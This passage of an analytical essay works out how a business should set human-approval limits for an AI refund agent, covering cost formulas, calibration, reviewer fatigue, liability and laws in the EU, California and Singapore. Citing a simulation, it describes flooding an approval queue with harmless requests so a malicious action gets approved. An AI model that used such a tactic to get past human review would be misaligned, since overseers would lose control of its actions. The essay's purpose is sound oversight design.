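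Elkan's contribution was to let the costs differ from case to case. In his example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses it $20 if it was legitimate. On these figures, the bank should refuse a payment of more than about $195 if it has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. The same reasoning applies to a dollar threshold for refunds.

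Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to passing a case on, regardless of who receives it. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) replaces this with a penalty that depends on how likely the expert is to be wrong. In the simplest version, the system should hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely as the model to get it right. The paper also shows that it can help to train the model and the hand-over rule together. If the shop's staff are good at judging photographs of damage but poor at checking purchase dates, a model with limited capacity should concentrate on dates.

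Their expert decides the case independently, but an approver sees the agent's proposal first and may go along with it. A test of how well employees judge refunds on their own could therefore overstate *d*.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) addresses which cases to review when staff don't have time for all of them. If every error costs the same and the probabilities are accurate, it is best to review the cases closest to 50%. Refund errors don't all cost the same, so the shop would do better with the ranking in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), which puts the cases with the largest expected saving first. With an 80% detection rate, reviewing a $50 refund that has a 45% chance of being wrong saves an expected $18, while reviewing a $3,400 refund that has only a 2% chance saves $54. Because the most valuable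 reviews come first, a second approver would save no more than the first.

### Confidence thresholds

A shop that sorts refunds by the agent's stated confidence can use the same formula, solved for *p* instead of *L*:

review when *p* > (*c* + *f* × *G*) ÷ (*d* × *L* + *f* × *G*)

With the shop's figures, a $30 refund needs a review if the agent is less than 83% sure. For the $340 coat the cut-off is 98.5%, and for a $3,400 refund it is 99.85%. The flat 90% rule from the first section is right only for refunds of about $52. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* argues more generally that no single confidence threshold suits cases with different losses, review costs and reviewers.

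The cut-offs are useful only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 98% of the refunds the agent marks as 98% certain turn out to be right. If only 90% are right, the shop should review refunds in that group from $52 upwards, but if it trusts the score, it will start at $262 and leave the ones in between unreviewed. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

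A shop can test calibration by grouping past refunds by score and counting how many in each group were right. This works well for scores around 90%. A score of 99.85% implies only three errors in 2,000 refunds, and few shops handle enough large refunds to measure that error rate reliably.

Some simple classifiers produce probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1 but still rank cases correctly. As a partial remedy, Elkan suggests finding the best cut-off by testing different values on past cases instead of relying on the stated probabilities. The shop might find, for example, that it can safely skip human review only for refunds scored above 99.5%.

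Telling a language model what is at stake when asking how sure it is may also be a mistake. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested four language models as code reviewers and compared the probabilities they gave when all mistakes carried the same penalty with those they gave under a stricter policy that set one penalty at ten. For all four models, the stricter policy's threshold produced larger losses when applied to the probabilities given under that policy than when applied to those given under equal penalties. This favours asking the model only for a probability and having ordinary software apply the penalties. Even then, at most 2.25% of the proposed changes were accepted, too few for a working approval policy.

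### Repeated errors and running totals

With an approval limit of $262, the agent can pay every $250 refund without human approval. If it wrongly pays 500 of them, the shop loses $125,000.

If 2% of refunds are wrong and the errors are independent, 500 refunds would contain about ten mistakes, costing $2,500 in total. But an agent's mistakes are often not independent. If someone loads last year's returns policy, the agent may get every refund on winter coats wrong. People can also exploit the limit, for instance by splitting a false $340 claim into two claims of $170.

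*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with agents, whose individually low-stakes actions may add up to severe harm. Reviewing every action would remove the benefit of having an agent, but a reviewer who looks only at overall patterns may recognise the harm too late. The paper proposes that the person or organisation in charge set rules and escalation conditions before the agent starts, then revise them after inspecting what it did. A running total is one such condition.

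The shop can calculate a limit on each day's total refunds much as it did for one refund. Suppose that on any day there is a 0.1% chance that a fault makes all the refunds wrong, that checking them costs $20, and that the check finds the fault 80% of the time. The check is then worth its cost once the day's total reaches $25,000. If ordinary refunds come to $20,000 a day, that limit leaves some room for normal variation, but the $5,000 cap suggested in the first section would stop the agent every morning.

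A daily total still misses slow losses. If the 500 wrong refunds are spread over 25 days, they add only $5,000 a day, which brings the total up to the limit but not over it. The shop would catch them sooner with separate totals for each product, refund reason and shopper, because $5,000 a day in refunds on one coat stands out.

Errors can also cause further errors. After a wrong refund the agent may record the item as returned and rely on that record when the shopper makes another claim. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a formula for the average cost per action:

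*T*(*a*) = *c* × (1 − *a*) + *h* × *a* × (1 + *β* × *a*)

Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *h* is the expected harm from one of them, and *β* measures how far errors spread. If errors don't spread, the business should review everything when *h* is greater than the review cost *c* and nothing when it is smaller. If errors do spread, it should review some actions even when *h* is smaller than *c*. In the paper's example, an agent whose expected harm is about a third of the review cost should run 78% of its actions without review. When the expected harm is 80% of the review cost, that share falls to 8%. The paper presents this as a conceptual model, not an estimate from data. The formula has no term for approvers who miss errors, so it probably makes review look more useful than it is.

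### Threshold and workload

The calculations so far assume that the approver catches 80% of errors no matter how many requests arrive. Suppose that 15 refunds exceed $262 on a normal day, and 30 do on a day in November. If each request beyond 15 lowers the detection rate by one percentage point, the rate drops to 65% and the formula gives a new threshold of $323.

A higher threshold shortens the queue, which raises the detection rate and changes the threshold the formula gives, so the shop has to calculate the threshold and the workload together. At $323, the approver sees about 24 requests a day (assuming that doubling the threshold halves the number of requests above it), detection recovers to 71%, and the formula gives $297. Repeating the calculation brings the threshold to about $304, with 26 requests a day and a detection rate of 69%.

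Even a $304 threshold is too low, because each extra request costs $4.20 to review and also makes the approver slightly worse at reviewing all the others. If the 26 refunds average $600, a drop of one percentage point in the detection rate costs about $3.12 a day, nearly as much as reviewing the extra request. The shop should raise the threshold further or pay for a second approver.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models this kind of feedback for a team whose members review AI drafts while other work waits. A reviewer should check a draft when its chance of being wrong exceeds θ/(κ*K*), where θ is the value of the reviewer's time, κ is the reviewer's skill and *K* is the loss from an error that gets through. This is close to the shop's rule, except that θ rises as the queue grows. In one example, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. Reviewers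 would then skip a draft with a 20% chance of error that they would have checked before. They skip more drafts because their time has become more valuable elsewhere, not because they are careless.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) adds reviewer carelessness to the calculation. The study used 125 proposed actions by a coding agent, many of them chosen to be difficult. Its simulated reviewer is perfect up to a set number of requests, called its capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer let through 42% of the dangerous actions when 64% of all actions were sent for approval, and 57% when all were sent. Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue and aren't measurements of real people. It seems plausible that measurements in a real workplace would point in the same direction,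 but the best percentage to send for approval could be quite different there.

The simulation also shows that an attacker could get a malicious request approved by first filling the queue with harmless ones. When the policy sent most routine actions for approval, 50 harmless requests gave a malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When the policy sent fewer routine actions, the attacker's success rate stayed at zero until about 100 harmless requests. A fraudster could try the same thing on the shop by filing dozens of ordinary claims just above the limit before the false one.

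Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system that tracks how many cases the reviewer has already handled. Their simulated reviewers improve during a warm-up period and then tire. On several image-classification tasks, the system beat methods that ignore fatigue, which suggests that a shop might want a higher threshold late in the afternoon than at ten in the morning.

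*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code from AI agents approved more of it over time while writing 28% fewer comments. The paper tentatively attributes this to habit but can't rule out justified trust. Either explanation would raise the threshold in the formula, since justified trust would mean a lower *p* and habit a lower *d*. The shop is safer only if *p* has fallen, which its approval rate alone can't show.

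At some volume, adjusting the threshold isn't enough. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) simulated a data-sharing network in which three central approvers checked drafts flagged by automatic rules. The approvers kept up when the network had 200 participants, but at 500 the queue grew without limit, even at the lowest drafting rate. Changing the rules also raised the share of drafts needing human review from 36.8% to 71.1%, so whoever writes the rules also decides how many approvers the business must employ.

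### When someone else bears part of the loss

The formula gives the best threshold for whoever's losses go into *L*. Suppose the shop sells goods for independent makers and charges them half of every refund. A wrong $400 refund now costs the shop $200 and the maker $200. A review would still save an expected $6.40 in total, but the shop would save only $3.20 and pay $4.20 for the review, so it does better to skip it. The shop's own best threshold doubles to about $525, and the makers pay half the cost of the wrong refunds it no longer catches.

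*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that a business will spend too little on checking its agent if it bears only a fraction of the harm the agent causes. That fraction approaches zero when liability is weak, enforcement is lax, or the harm is spread thinly and appears late. The paper adds that checking benefits other businesses by producing precedents, tools and knowledge about failures, but no single business gets paid for those benefits.

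Wrongly refused refunds are a worse case. If the agent refuses a valid $340 claim and the shopper gives up, the shop keeps the $340. It loses only if shoppers complain, sue or stop buying. Zhu and Cai note that an agent's actions can harm people who never delegated anything to it, and argue that these people need separate ways to be notified, object and get a remedy. Letting shoppers easily appeal to a person makes wrongful refusals more expensive for the shop, which gives it a reason to review more refusals.

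### The cheapest way to avoid an error

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the "cheapest cost avoider" is one way to divide responsibility. Under it, the party that could have prevented an accident most cheaply bears the cost, which gives that party a reason to prevent such accidents.

Which party can prevent a refund error at the lowest cost depends on the error. Suppose the model confuses day and month and reads 3 April as 4 March. The platform could fix this once for $50,000, while 1,000 shops each spending $500 on their own check would spend $500,000 in total. But if a shop has loaded last year's returns policy, an employee can correct it in a minute, and the platform may have no way of knowing the policy is out of date.

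On this reasoning, the shop should mostly set the threshold, because it already has the cost figures and can test its approver by slipping a few false claims into the queue. The platform can estimate *p* better, especially for small customers. A shop with 50 refunds a month and a 2% error rate has one error a month on average, so it would need years to tell whether the true rate is 1% or 2%.

Even that advantage has limits. A platform can observe the call that pays the refund, but it won't learn that the coat never arrived at the warehouse unless the customer reports it. It may know how often its model misreads dates in tests without knowing how often a particular shop's refunds are wrong.

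### Formal and real authority

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). Someone with the right to decide may have to follow a better-informed party's recommendation.

The shop has formal authority over the refund limit. But if it has no figures of its own and copies $200 from a vendor's sample, the vendor has in effect chosen the limit. Similarly, an approver who sees only an order number and an amount has the right to reject the refund, but will usually follow the agent's recommendation.

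*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, lists what an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. It also warns that another company may hold the necessary logs. Customers who are allowed to choose a threshold can't choose well without the error data.

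Baum and colleagues caution that this kind of economics usually assumes an agent has its own interests, which the right incentives can align with those of whoever it acts for. The shop can't offer its refund agent a bonus for accuracy, for example. The assumption fits the shop's relationship with the platform much better, because both are companies with money at stake.

### Employees, models and regulators

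An individual support employee has poor incentives for setting a threshold, because she has to do each review while the shop bears the loss from a wrong refund. If she chose the threshold herself, she would probably set it far too high on a busy day. She could reasonably have the power to send extra cases for review, but not to let more through without it.

The model can help estimate *p*, but it shouldn't choose the limit. It would need the shop's costs to do that, and the experiment with code reviewers suggests that giving it those costs can distort its probability estimates.

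A regulator can take into account the losses that fall on makers and shoppers, but it would struggle to set a dollar figure because the right number depends on each shop's detection rate and staff costs. It could instead make the shop pay for the whole loss. The shop would then arrive at $262 by itself, using information that no regulator has. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that, under such liability, companies selling agents would compete on their ability to cover the losses. But liability works only if somebody notices the harm and claims for it, and few people will sue over $400.

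### A platform minimum or the customer's choice

A platform could set a minimum level of review, such as human approval for every refund above $200, that customers may tighten but not relax. This would protect customers who never think about the setting, those with too few refunds to estimate an error rate, and outsiders whose losses customers ignore.

The minimum would also force some businesses to waste money. For a shop whose agent is wrong 0.5% of the time, the best threshold is about $1,050. Reviewing its $500 refunds would cost $4.20 each and save $2 on average. If the shop couldn't hire another approver, the extra requests would leave less attention for the $3,400 refunds, so the minimum could make the shop less safe.

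Reasonable people may also want different limits. Turan had a language model judge the 125 coding actions as three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 safe, and the cautious one 45. The reviewers were simulated, but businesses probably differ in the same way, and a platform has no obvious basis for deciding which is right.

The strongest reason to set a minimum requirement for human approval is that an agent's mistakes can harm outsiders. A shop that pays for its own wrong refunds bears most of the loss from a bad threshold, and it has the information and motive to correct it. But a business whose agent wrongly turns down a tenant or a claimant may never bear the loss. Anthropic's exemption for wholly favourable decisions makes a similar distinction, and a platform can set such a requirement without knowing any customer's margins.

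The platforms have published two reasons for leaving the dollar figure open. Anthropic is concerned about the friction of constant prompts, and OpenAI wants to leave customers in control. Competition may also play a part, since a platform that insisted on approvals might lose business to one that didn't, but this is an inference and doesn't appear as a reason in the documents described in the previous section.

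Platforms may avoid naming a threshold figure because they fear being blamed if it proves wrong, but this is only a guess. Liability could also lead them to set stricter limits themselves, if they expected to pay for errors. Jenkins and colleagues note that revised EU rules allow software to count as a product for no-fault liability, which might create that expectation.

A platform could do more without setting the limits itself. It could refuse to activate a payment tool until the customer had entered one limit for single refunds and another for the running total, and it could publish error rates for common tasks to help customers choose. Customers could then no longer leave the limits unset, but one that didn't care about other people's losses could still enter $1 million.

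## Laws, rulings and official guidance on who decides

Legislators have restricted customers' choice of limits, though they rarely specify an amount. A customer that enters a limit of $1 million may still be breaking the law. Laws on automated decisions mostly list subjects, such as hiring and lending, where a business must involve a person who can change the result. Older rules for electronic payments and stock trading use sums of money, so they are closer to the shop's $200 rule.

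### How the EU AI Act divides oversight

The EU AI Act splits human oversight between the "provider" and the "deployer" of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the customer. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

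Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Suppose a software company sells employers an agent that screens job applicants. The company could build an interface that shows each proposed rejection beside the CV, and say in its instructions that a recruiter should confirm every one. The employer would then have to appoint a recruiter who understands the tool and has the authority to overrule it. The supplier would propose the threshold and the customer would provide the reviewer, which reverses the arrangement in most platform documents. The company could instead say that a recruiter should check one rejection in twenty. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires only that oversight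 measures be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, so a regulator would have to argue that one in twenty falls short.

Most of Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what a human overseer must be able to do: understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse an output, and stop the system. A recruiter with all these abilities could still click "confirm" 300 times an hour.

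Article 14 sets only one number, which applies to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a list. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum uses where it would be disproportionate. Legislators could write such a rule because every case turns on whether the system has identified the right person.

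Article 14(5) sets the number of approvers and requires them to be competent, but it doesn't set a detection rate. If each approver catches 80% of false matches and they work independently, two approvers miss 4%, compared with 20% for one. If each catches only 13.6%, like the weak approver in the previous section, two still miss about 75%.

The Act's "provider" is often a company other than the platform. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the system are regulated separately. If the shop builds its own refund agent on an OpenAI model and uses it under its own name, OpenAI is the provider of the model, while the shop is both provider and deployer of the agent. If the agent were high-risk, the shop would have to design the oversight as well as staff it. A deployer also becomes a provider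 if it gives a general system a high-risk purpose, for example by having an office assistant rank job applicants.

None of these duties applies yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the EU has postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for listed uses such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. Once the duties apply, companies that breach the oversight duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

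### Whether the refund agent is covered

Articles 14 and 26 probably don't apply to the refund agent, because retail refunds are not in any of the eight areas of use that the Act lists as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, meaning those used in these areas or in certain regulated products.

Nannini and colleagues reach the same result in a table of common agents. For a customer-service agent that processes refunds, they list Article 50, which requires a business to tell people they are dealing with an AI system. The agent becomes high-risk if the business uses it in credit or insurance decisions. So if the shopper with the torn coat asks to pay for a replacement in instalments, and the agent assesses whether she can afford it, that assessment may be high-risk even though the $340 refund was not. The list of high-risk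 uses exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its credit category, so a tool that only flags suspicious refund claims would probably not be high-risk either.

The list is based on harm to people's rights and safety, so it leaves out most of the shop's own losses. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices, lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. An agent with the same weakness could handle refunds without triggering any duty under Article 14, and the shop would have to notice the problem itself.

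Standards bodies may provide more specific instructions. The European organisations CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, but according to Nannini and colleagues it had not reached public consultation by early 2026. The AI Office, the European Commission body that helps enforce the Act, had published no guidance specifically on agents by then. A company planning an agent for 2027 therefore has to work out for itself what effective oversight means when the agent takes forty steps between human decisions.

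### Decisions made solely by machine

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, has no list of high-risk systems. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A business may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the business relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

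It isn't clear that a refused refund is significant enough. If consumer law entitles the shopper to her $340, the refusal withholds money she is owed, but she keeps her legal right to it and can go to court. The article sets no amount above which an effect is significant. Losing $340 could matter a great deal to a shopper on a low income and very little to a wealthier one.

Where Article 22 does apply, the shop could still let the agent refuse refunds without prior human approval, provided automation is necessary for the contract and an employee reviews any refusal a shopper objects to. Shoppers would then decide which refusals are reviewed. This costs the shop much less than reviewing every refusal, but it helps only those who object. If the agent wrongly refuses 100 claims and ten shoppers object, the other 90 wrong refusals stand.

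The Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword the article so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier for a shop to use the contract exception, since an employee can nearly always decide a refund.

A business can't avoid Article 22 by adding an approver who approves everything. EU data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions require meaningful oversight by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the result. An employee who sees only an order number and a figure would have trouble meeting that standard.

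### When the supplier makes the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to someone with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the figure. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

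The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that SCHUFA's calculation is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

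This weakens the claim that only the customer decides. Suppose a vendor gives every shopper a refund-fraud score from 0 to 100, and the shop refuses claims from anyone below 40. The shop chose that threshold, but if its staff hardly ever depart from the score, the vendor may be making an automated decision too, and would need its own legal basis. The Court looked at what Aghion and Tirole call real authority as well as formal authority.

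The ruling may also give vendors a reason to care how their scores are used. If an approver at the shop confirms 99% of the proposed refusals, that is evidence that the shop draws strongly on the score, while overturning a third of them is evidence against. The vendor can't see these rates unless its contract requires the shop to report them. So a vendor that wants to show it isn't making the decisions could insist on human review and check that it happens, which the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic don't do.

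The ruling's reach is uncertain. SCHUFA scores named people from its own records. The judgment did not deal with the different position of a company that supplies a general language model and processes the shopper's complaint only on the shop's instructions. It also did not specify where the cut-off should be.

In a later ruling, in December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered a tool that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. It sent the case back to a lower court because the outcome depended on how far the estimate determined what job-centre advisers did.

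A phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough (case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). If the credit agency claims a trade secret, a court or authority has to see the material and weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation. Because the contract was worth so little, a threshold based on price would have missed the harm of being refused it.

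### California's test of human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decision-making specify more precisely what a person has to do. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions must comply with the main requirements by 1 January 2027. They apply when a business uses software to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare.

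Software substantially replaces a person if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, the reviewer must meet three conditions:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision

A lender can check its own approval screen against these conditions. If the screen shows only "reject applicant 4417, yes or no?", the reviewer may understand the question and have the power to say no, but has nothing to analyse, so the lender would fail the second condition. To pass, it would have to show the applicant's income, debts and payment history, and give the reviewer enough time to read them. The rules don't specify how much time is enough, so a dispute would probably depend on evidence such as logs.

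California lets the lender choose whether to use a reviewer. A lender without one must notify applicants before it uses the system, explain the results on request, and usually let people opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if applicants can appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. A lender whose reviewers meet all three conditions is exempt from these duties, so it can compare the cost of human review with the cost of meeting them.

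California's privacy law provides for fines of up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional, before adjustment for inflation. At the shop's cost of $4.20 per review, a chance of about 0.17% of a $2,500 fine would be enough to justify a review. A loan review takes longer than a refund review, but even at $42 a case, it would be justified if the lender expected a fine in about one case in sixty.

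Under the rules, a business that trains such a system on personal information and supplies it to another business must also share any facts it has that the customer needs for its own risk assessment. If the customer is a lender, these could include evidence of how often the system wrongly rejects people.

Ordinary refunds probably fall outside the rules. The definition of financial services includes "transmitting or exchanging funds", but a shop refunding a coat it sold seems unlikely to be offering a financial service. The definition expressly includes instalment plans, so the shop would again have to look more closely at the credit check for the replacement coat than at the refund.

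California also adopted a law in 2026 against firing decisions made by AI alone, after the governor vetoed an earlier bill on automated management in 2025. A rule of this kind requires human approval for a particular kind of decision, regardless of the employee's salary or the employer's losses.

### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore has written more specifically about agents, but mostly in guidance. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) dates IMDA's framework to 22 January 2026 and describes it as guidance for all organisations that deploy agents in the country. One of its four themes is making people "meaningfully accountable". IMDA suggests human approval for irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, as described earlier, and also at boundaries the user has set and for high-stakes decisions, though each organisation has to decide what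 counts as high-stakes.

Researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 set out a similar division of work. Developers build the means for an agent to pause and ask a person, while deployers choose the forms of oversight and adjust them to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. Developers are also supposed to use data on how agents perform to determine when approval requirements can be relaxed, which gives them at least a say in when to raise the threshold. They can only do this if they can see how the agent performs in the customer's business, and a platform can't see that if it never learns, for example, whether a coat was returned.

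The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued AI risk guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to every financial institution. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that they cover AI agents. Boards and senior managers must set a clear risk appetite, and the institution remains accountable for AI that another company built or runs. If it can't bring an outside product's risk within that appetite, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the product.

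MAS doesn't name an amount either. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, institutions should assess the consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy the system has, then apply controls in proportion. Basic policies are enough for proofreading emails, but credit decisions and insurance underwriting call for much stricter controls. MAS leaves the details to the insurer, which could reasonably let an agent pay small travel claims alone but require it to send every refusal to a person.

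Under the Monetary Authority of Singapore's (MAS) guidelines on AI risk management, financial institutions have until 7 October 2027 to set up governance and risk assessment. Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, reports in *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* that human oversight is part of the second phase, due a year later. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether AI agents need additional guidance.

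Guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) are not law, and an institution that ignores them doesn't commit an offence. But MAS supervises financial institutions continuously and can take the failure into account when it assesses an institution's risk. A bank therefore has more reason to follow MAS guidelines than a retailer has to follow guidance from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

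MAS also developed a technical design for the gate, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), with banks and technology firms, and published it on 3 July 2026. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR places a check between an agent and the systems it acts on. The check covers the agent's identity and authority, and the institution's controls and risk thresholds. The action then runs, runs with a flag for monitoring, goes to a person for review, or is rejected. A tamper-evident log records the proposed action, the rules applied and the result.

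Suppose an insurer sets a $5,000 limit and its AI agent proposes to pay a $9,000 claim. SAFR would hold the payment until a person approved it if the insurer had chosen human review for claims over the limit. If it had chosen to flag them instead, the payment would go out immediately and a person would learn of it afterwards. SAFR allows both settings, but only human review counts as approval in the sense used here.

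An institution can install the check either by having the agent produce a record before each proposed action or by having a gateway intercept the calls the agent sends to other systems. The gateway looks harder to bypass because it doesn't rely on the agent to start the check.

SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation and doesn't indicate what MAS will require later. Another weakness of checks like this one, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), is that outsiders can't inspect the limits they enforce. The paper proposes a written profile of what each agent may do and how well the evidence supports it. Without something similar, a shopper or a partner bank would know that an insurer had a check but not whether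 the limit was $5,000 or $5 million.

| Rule | Who arranges human review | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The provider designs it and the deployer staffs it | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, for high-risk systems |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whoever makes the decision, which can include a score supplier | Binding now |
| California's privacy rules | The business using the system, if it chooses review over notices and opt-outs | Binding, with existing users due to comply by January 2027 |
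| IMDA's agent framework | The organisation deploying the agent | Voluntary |
| MAS guidelines | The financial institution | Supervisory expectations, in phases from October 2027 |
| SAFR | The financial institution | Voluntary |

### Payment limits tied to fraud rates

EU payment law sets numerical thresholds. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a bank must normally ask a payer for two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code sent to a phone, before an online payment goes through. This check, called strong customer authentication, shows that the payer agreed to the payment, and the code is tied to the amount and the recipient.

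A 2018 regulation lets payment companies skip the step for payments that look low-risk, up to a limit that depends on their fraud record. The company must check each payment for warning signs, such as unusual spending, and keep its fraud rate for that type of payment at or below a reference rate.

| Exemption limit | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, transfers | Limit × card rate |
|---|---|---|---|
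| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% | €0.05 |

The last column is a rough calculation of the expected fraud on a card payment at the limit. It isn't a true probability for any one payment, because the official rate covers all of the company's online card payments, including those where the payer did authenticate. Still, as in the shop's formula, a lower rate allows a higher limit.

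The company must also calculate its fraud rate every quarter, dividing the value of fraudulent payments by the value of all payments of that type. It counts fraud even if it later recovers the money. If the rate goes above the reference level, the company must report this to its regulator. After two consecutive quarters above that level, it loses the exemption until the rate comes back down. Auditors check the method and the figures every year. An outside auditor does this in the first year and at least every three years after that.

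The same regulation also limits running totals. A payment company may skip authentication for online payments of up to €30, but only until the payments since the last authentication total more than €100 or number more than five. This prevents a thief with stolen card details from making 200 payments of €29 without authentication. A running cap on the shop's refunds serves the same purpose.

Companies are careful with the exemptions because a company that skips strong authentication to make payment easier is liable if something goes wrong. If the payer's bank doesn't require strong authentication, the payer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. If the merchant or its payment company fails to accept strong authentication, it has to compensate the payer's bank.

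These 2018 limits remain in use until the EU's new payment rules apply. In November 2025, negotiators from the Parliament and the member states agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation to replace the law behind the limits. It makes payment companies liable for customers' losses in more cases, including when they fail to put fraud prevention in place. The European Banking Authority will have to write new technical standards for authentication.

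### Brokers' limits and Knight Capital

US securities regulation instead requires the business to choose a limit and prove that it works. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. It applies to brokers that trade on an exchange themselves or let customers trade through their connection. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange without any check.

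The SEC's rule requires a broker to set credit or capital limits in advance and to block orders that would exceed them. The broker must also reject orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The limits must be appropriate, but the SEC doesn't specify dollar amounts.

The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund can't raise its own limit, and the broker can't leave the checks to the fund's software. However, a broker may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, under a written contract. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

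Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost over $460 million in 2012 after it set a limit but didn't connect it to anything. That summer, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. The eighth still held an old function that nobody had used for years, and on 1 August the new instructions triggered it. The system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders.

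According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not linked that account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. Staff relied on a monitoring tool that sent no alerts, so somebody had to watch it. Before trading began, an internal system had sent 97 emails pointing to an error in the old function, but nobody acted on them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

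Knight was losing more than $10 million a minute, so an employee who took two minutes to assess the problem, as an approver does for a refund, would have let it lose another $20 million. Knight had some supervision and a numerical limit, but it had no block that worked while people were still finding out what had gone wrong.

The order also criticised the chief executive's certification. He certified that Knight had processes for reviewing its controls, but the rule required him to certify that the controls themselves complied. A business could make the same mistake by certifying only that it has an approval policy for its refund agent.

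### What would carry over to agents

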